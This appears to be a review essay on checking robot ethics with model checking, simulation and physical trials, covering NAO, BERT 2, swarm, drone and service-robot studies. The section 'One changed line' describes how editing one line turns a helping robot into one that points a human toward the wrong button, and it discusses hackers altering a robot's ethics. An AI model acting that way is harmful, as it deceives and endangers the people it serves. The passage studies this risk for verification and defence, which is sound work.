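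Formal checks of ethical requirements now extend beyond robots. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes how Priya and Rao used automated theorem proving to check fairness and explainability in COMPAS, which predicts whether offenders will reoffend, and in a system that predicts loan outcomes.

### Proving conformity to the wrong rules

The main objection to this work is that proving a robot follows its rules does not show that the rules are right. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that their proofs for the NAO robot established that it followed the chosen preferences, but not that those preferences matched the values of the people concerned. The objection matters in practice because buyers of a robot advertised as "verified ethical" will probably assume that someone has shown its behaviour to be good, when the proof may only show that the robot consistently follows a ranking that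 one programmer chose.

Drechsler and Plump reply that formal rules at least let people see what they disagree about. In their demonstration program, protecting life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. If an attacker asks where someone is, the program ranks a lie above the truth because life has the higher priority, but it still records the lie as a violation of truthfulness. A hospital and a newspaper could run the same program with different priorities for privacy, and anyone could point to the line where they differ. If two actions violate equally many principles at every priority, the program reports that it cannot decide instead of picking one arbitrarily.

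This is a good reply, but it depends on people understanding the consequences of the rules. The smart home's rules were fully explicit, yet its programmers didn't realise that the rules forbade an evacuation. Once they knew, they could trace the problem to a single condition and argue about how to solve it, because the rules were explicit. Explicit rules are therefore most open to dispute when someone also checks them against scenarios. When a dilemma has no agreed answer, nobody can write the scenario property, and a proof can only show which side the robot takes.

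Dennis and Fisher suggest a similar check for systems that learn their users' values. If such a system stores what it has learned as explicit rules, it could repeat the verification against standard scenarios after each change and warn people when a user's preferences conflict with ordinary ethics.

### One changed line

A proof also applies only to the checked version of the code. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) showed that a small change can turn a helpful robot into a harmful one. Two NAO robots, one standing in for a human, played a game with a correct button and a wrong button on the floor. The proxy human did not know which button was correct, but the other robot did. About once a second, that robot predicted the results of five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button or pointing to either button. It assumed that the proxy human would go wherever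 it pointed.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in an earlier paper also titled *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, give the formula for scoring the predictions. With d for the final distance in metres from the wrong button, a player's score is

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A player who ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one who ends up a metre or more away scores almost 1. The robot then chose the action with the highest value, and one line of code determined whose score counted:

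| Version | Value of an action | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Points to the correct button if the human is heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | The robot's own score | Goes to the correct button itself, even if it blocks the human |
| Aggressive | The human's score with a minus sign | Points to the wrong button if the human is heading for the correct one |

The robots behaved as intended in all three versions. The paper shows three runs for each version and each initial choice by the proxy human, which is enough for a demonstration of this kind.

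All three versions always select the action with the highest value, but the property "no other action is better for the human" holds only for the ethical version. A model checker would find a counterexample in the other two, but only if someone ran it again after the change.

Vanderelst and Winfield worry about dishonest manufacturers, users who can adjust a robot's ethics and, most of all, hackers. They consider encrypting the rules or having the robot confirm them with a secure server. In 2016 they proposed disabling the robot if this confirmation failed, but in 2018 they proposed disabling only its ethical rules. They doubt that either measure would stop a determined attacker, and they question whether safety-critical robots such as driverless cars should make ethical decisions at all.

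Their argument seems stronger against user-adjustable ethics than against ethical modules in general. The aggressive robot could do harm because it could predict the human's actions, and a driverless car needs to predict pedestrians' movements to avoid collisions. The car would keep that ability even if its ethical module were removed. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that cars without explicit ethics are harder to turn into weapons, because an explicit module concentrates control over the car's behaviour in a few rules. That concentration also makes the module practical to verify.

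Changes can also be legitimate. De Sanctis and colleagues designed their rehabilitation robot so that people can add or remove ethical rules while it is operating. A separate program enforces the loaded rules, and it added almost no delay in tests in simulation and on a real robot. A proof made before deployment would not cover a rule that staff added later, and enforcing the rules cannot resolve a contradiction between them. Staff would need to recheck the rules for conflicts after every change, since a single rule about consent was enough to stop the home-care robot from calling for help in a fire.

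## Using model checking, simulation and physical tests together

Proofs and physical trials can each reveal problems that the other misses. In *A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2019) propose corroborative verification, in which engineers check the same requirement with several methods and compare the results. If the results differ, the engineers find the cause and correct it. Dennis and colleagues suggested causes for the e-puck mismatch but did not test them.

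### Handing over an object

The test case was BERT 2, a humanoid upper body that helps a person assemble a table. BERT 2 picks up an object, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person looks at the object, puts a hand on it and pulls gently. The robot should let go only if its sensors confirm the person's gaze, hand position and pull.

The team wrote requirements, partly drawn from safety standards. The robot had to hand over the object if the person was ready and keep it if the person was not. It had to start at restricted speed, and its hand had to move slower than 250 mm/s within 10 cm of a person. The main requirement was a success rate of at least 95% for a factory or 60% for a research laboratory. The team compared the methods on this rate because yes-or-no results can agree even when the models behind them differ a lot.

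For model checking, they wrote about 300 lines of PRISM code representing the person, the robot and its sensors. For simulation, they ran the robot's real control code in Gazebo, a physics simulator, with a simulated head and hand. In the laboratory, ten volunteers each made ten handovers after some practice.

| Method, in order of use | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| PRISM with guessed sensor errors | over 99.99% |
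| Simulation, 100 runs | 80% |
| Laboratory, 100 trials | 88% |
| Simulation after tuning, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| PRISM with measured sensor errors | over 99.99% |
| PRISM with one reading per sensor | 90.0% |
| PRISM with grip failures added | 88.2% |
| PRISM with software crashes added | 88.0% |

### Where the disagreements came from

The first two results differed because the simulated robot dropped the object in about 20% of runs, while the robot in the PRISM model could not drop anything. The team then tested the real robot's grip separately, and it failed 3 times in 100, so both models had been wrong. The simulator still contained placeholder values for properties such as inertia, which the team replaced with more realistic ones.

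The PRISM model also had a less obvious mistake, which was to apply the measured 7% sensor error rate to each reading, when 7% was the share of whole handovers that failed. In the model, a sensor that missed the person's pull could try again at the next reading, and the robot waited up to 100 s. If each reading is independent, a sensor that misses 7% of the time will miss five times in a row only about twice in a million, so replacing the guessed sensor errors with measured ones barely changed the result. The team corrected the mistake by allowing each sensor one reading per handover.

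Another disagreement came from the wording of a requirement. The robot failed to hand the object to a ready person in 10 of 98 laboratory trials, but in none of 446 simulated ones. In the simulator's automatic check, "the person is ready" was coded as "the sensors report that the person is ready", so a sensor error could never count as a violation.

The robot itself was at fault when it started too fast, as it did in 20 of 98 laboratory trials and 63 of 500 simulated ones. The team recommended limiting the robot's speed when it resets its position.

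### Agreement by construction

The three final figures are so close that the team reports an average of 87.9% ± 0.1%. This greatly overstates the certainty. The final PRISM result is simply a product of four success probabilities:

(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The first three factors come from failures the team counted in the laboratory, and the last comes from the simulator. PRISM's 88.0% is essentially the laboratory's 88% calculated another way, so the two were almost bound to agree. The team had also tuned the simulator to the laboratory results. For example, they lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 N to 1 N by trial and error until the sensor failed about as often as in the trials.

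The 100 trials alone give a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%. That is enough to conclude that BERT 2 meets the 60% requirement and misses the 95% one, at least for trained and cooperative volunteers.

To confirm a model independently, engineers must hold back some data while fitting it. In the published results, the first five volunteers completed 43 of 50 handovers, and the other five completed 45 of 50. A model fitted to the first group would have predicted a success rate of about 86% for the second, whose actual rate was 90%. With so few trials, chance easily explains that difference, so the model would have passed a modest but real test. Splitting the data by volunteer is better than splitting it by trial, because individual volunteers succeeded between 6 and 10 times out of 10, and trials with the same person may resemble each other.

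### The person who was not ready

The requirement closest to an ethical rule is that the robot must not hand the object to someone who isn't ready. The methods found no violation, but none of them seems to have tested this requirement properly.

Every volunteer in the laboratory was ready, so the team could not have seen a sensor wrongly report that an unready person was ready. Having seen no such error, they set its probability to zero, and with that setting PRISM gave a probability of 1 that the robot obeys the rule. The simulator's check passed in 53 tests. In the same runs, the pressure sensor missed a ready person 32 times and the location sensor 21 times. These misses also add up to 53, so the simulated person was presumably ready in those tests too.

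Engineers can catch this problem by counting how many tests met the condition of each requirement. Webster and colleagues did so and point out that no laboratory test met the condition of this requirement.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show | Example from BERT 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | That no execution of the model breaks a requirement, or how probable a violation is | Effects that the model leaves out | The PRISM model had no distances or speeds, so the team could not check three requirements with it |
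| Simulation | Faults in the real control code over many runs | That the simulated physics is right, or that a rare fault never occurs | The control code crashed once in 500 runs |
| Physical tests | That a failure happens on the real robot, and roughly how often | Situations that nobody stages, and most rare faults | No trial included an unready person |

A fault that occurs once in 500 runs has an 82% chance of not appearing in 100 laboratory trials. Even extensive testing can miss a serious fault. Fraser, Giaquinta and colleagues mention a driverless car from Caltech that was eliminated from a 2007 competition because of a problem that thousands of hours of simulation and over 3,000 miles of field tests had not revealed.

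### A swarm model filled with simulation data

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to five robots in a cloakroom. The robots wander at random, lift any carrier they find and take it to a deposit area. No robot may enter a zone in front of the fire exit, and at most one may be in the buffer zone around it.

The team took the probabilities in their PRISM models from simulations. They ran a simple simulator 1,000 times and a detailed one, built with Gazebo, 10 times. They averaged the runs and sorted the probabilities into five levels to keep the models small. Finally, they ran five trials with physical robots.

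| Average time per 200 s run | Detailed simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the exit zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the buffer zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the buffer zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The simulations and the physical trials agree that the swarm violates the fire exit requirement. One violation is enough to establish this, however inaccurate the times are. The simulated and physical times differ by up to a factor of four. The team attributes this to the robots' random movements and to small inaccuracies that accumulate in the simulator, and suggests that the difference might shrink over many trials. More trials would average out the effect of the random movements, but not the inaccuracies. All three times were longer with the physical robots, so the difference may have a systematic cause. However, there were only five trials, and the tracking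 cameras had no position data for 10% to 21% of the time.

PRISM could not confirm that the detailed simulation was right, because the model it checked was based on that simulation and reproduces its results. In the model, a robot is in the exit zone in 46 of 200 states, which matches the simulator's 46 s out of 200.

The modelling also showed that the simulated robots spent more time avoiding obstacles than working, and it helped the verifiers notice that the simple simulator had no separate state for dropping off a carrier. The swarm's second requirement, that fewer than 10% of the robots stand still outside the deposit area for over 10 s, also needs reconsidering, because with five robots, a single one standing still is already 20%.

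Engineers can also use data to decide which events a model should allow, without estimating how likely they are. Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2016) did this for the 31 decision rules of a home robot in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*. They first made the modelled person follow a log of activities from real experiments, then let the activities occur unpredictably, and finally let them overlap. A property proved this way may still fail if the person does something not in the log.

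### PRISM against random sampling

Monte Carlo simulation runs a model many times with random events and counts the outcomes. If it uses exactly the same model as PRISM, its frequencies must approach PRISM's probabilities as the number of runs grows. For a probability p and n runs, the frequency will be within about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

of p in 95% of samples. For the human in the e-puck grid who falls with probability 0.71875, this margin is about 0.9 percentage points with 10,000 runs and 0.09 with a million.

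Suppose someone ran the grid program 10,000 times and this human fell in 65% of the runs. Chance could not plausibly explain the gap. Either the program and the PRISM model would contain different assumptions, or the export, the query or one of the tools would contain an error. A result of 72% would support the export but not the assumption that humans move half of the time, because both calculations use that assumption.

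*A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (Ireland, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) compared a PRISM model with 2,000 Monte Carlo runs of the same mission, in which a drone searches a laboratory for two objects and carries them to a drop site. The simulator calculated continuous flight, while the PRISM model moved the drone between squares on a grid. The PRISM model also replaced uncertain durations with upper and lower limits in whole seconds, so it gave results as ranges. For example, picking up an object took 0.01 s in simulation, so the PRISM model used limits of 0 s and 1 s.

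| | PRISM | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Mission succeeds | 66.1–89.1% | 87.5% |
| Actuator fault | 1.8–4.1% | 3.35% |
| Average mission time | 101.3–223.7 s | 137.2 s |

Every simulated value lies within PRISM's range, a result Ireland and colleagues call promising for a first investigation. But the ranges are too wide for this to be a strict test. In one place the paper gives the simulated success rate as "almost 80%" instead of 87.5%, and both figures fall within PRISM's range.

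The wide ranges also make a possible inconsistency easy to miss. The PRISM model uses an actuator fault probability of 0.00018 per second, based on the simulations. At that rate, with an average mission time of 137.2 s, about 49 of the 2,000 missions should have had a fault, but 67 did. A surplus that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Perhaps the average leaves out some of the time in which faults could occur, but engineers should trace gaps like this.

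The two methods also shared data. Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues explain in *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM* that the action times in the PRISM models came from small simulations. The comparison therefore tested whether the team had combined the actions correctly, not whether the simulated drone flies like a real one.

PRISM is much faster than simulation. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM*, by Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues, describes a version of their model with three objects and about 116 million states. PRISM built the model in 8 minutes and checked each property in 5 to 14 minutes, whereas 10,000 simulation runs took over two weeks. Engineers can therefore use PRISM to compare many designs and simulate only the most promising ones in detail.

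### Keeping the evidence current

Even strong evidence that a robot is safe becomes outdated when engineers update the robot or its surroundings change. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a framework that links each safety claim to the evidence for it. If a runtime monitor detects a broken assumption, or confidence in a claim falls below a threshold such as 0.95, the framework reopens the claim. After a software update, engineers would identify the affected claims and repeat only the necessary checks.

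So far the team has built only the part that applies before deployment, for an imagined nuclear inspection robot. They use RoboChart models to check the logic, such as whether the robot slows down after a radiation warning, and PRISM to calculate risks. Whenever an engineer saves the properties file, a plug-in reruns PRISM and rewrites the safety argument with the new results. The team still links the RoboChart results by hand.

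The plug-in saves clerical work and avoids copying errors, but it cannot tell whether a formula matches its description. The paper describes one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. The formula is:

```
P>=1 [ F (rad=1 & sw=1) ]
```

This means the robot is certain to be in Caution mode during a warning at some point in the mission. The property could hold for a robot that ignored one warning and obeyed the next. It could also fail on a mission without any warnings, even if the robot worked perfectly. Automatic updates would carry such a mistake from one version of the safety argument to the next.

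### Ninety ethical conflicts

*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) tests an ethical module in simulation. A robot is guiding one person when another asks for help. Each user has ranked six reasons for giving someone precedence, such as having a small child or being elderly, from 1 to 5. The robot considers the conflict from each user's point of view. A user gives way if the other person's reasons add up to more under that user's own ranking. If neither gives way, the robot applies a default rule such as first come, first served.

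The team invented ten users, which gives 45 pairs. For each pair, they worked out by hand who should get the robot, once with the first user interrupting the second and once the other way round. The robot's decision matched the expected one in all 90 cases. In separate timing tests, most decisions took between 1 and 1.6 seconds.

The team derived the expected answers from the same profiles, so this result, like the proofs for other ethical modules, shows that the program follows its rules but not that the rules are right. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* describes a more independent standard, the "ethical Turing test" proposed by Anderson and colleagues, which compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's.

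Ninety cases are also a tiny sample of the roughly 10¹² possible ordered pairs of users. Each user has six ranks from 1 to 5, which allow 15,625 profiles, and each of the six reasons may or may not apply to the user, so there are a million possible users.

The study reports that each pair got the same result whichever user interrupted, but the published rules do not guarantee this. Suppose a parent with a small child ranks "elderly" 4 and "small child" 2, while an elderly man does the opposite. Each would give way to the other. The robot always considers the interrupting user's request first, so whoever interrupts gets the robot. A model checker could find this case by searching for pairs whose result depends on who interrupts. The result may be acceptable, since both users are happy to give way, but the designers should know about it.

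Reichert and colleagues did not attempt a formal proof or use a physical robot, and they list trials with real users and robots as future work.

### What a full test of an ethical module would involve

A search of the literature found no study that used model checking, simulation-based testing and physical trials on an ethical module, compared the results and traced the causes of any differences. Benjumea and colleagues used all three methods, but on a safety program whose only rule is to stop near obstacles. Bremner and colleagues combined proofs with physical trials of an ethical module, but reported no success rate to compare with a model's prediction.

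The e-puck experiment would be a good place to start. Engineers could measure the robots' speeds, position errors and differences in starting time in runs with one proxy human, and use only these data to set the probabilities in a PRISM model. They would also run the robot's actual ethical code in a simulator. Before any run with two proxy humans, they would write down each method's prediction of how often the robot will rescue neither, one or both.

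The runs with two proxy humans would then test the models, because nobody would have used those runs to fit them. If the PRISM model predicted complete failures in about 42% of runs and the physical robots failed about as often, this would be much stronger evidence for the model than if someone had adjusted it to give 42%. If only the simulator predicted the failures, the engineers would look for something missing from the PRISM model, such as rescues that take several decisions. If both predicted success and the robots failed, the most likely causes would be assumptions that the two models share.

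The team would also have to stage every kind of situation in which the ethical rules make a difference, including ones where the robot should do nothing. Otherwise the team might get matching results from every method while leaving a rule untested, as with BERT 2 and the unready person.
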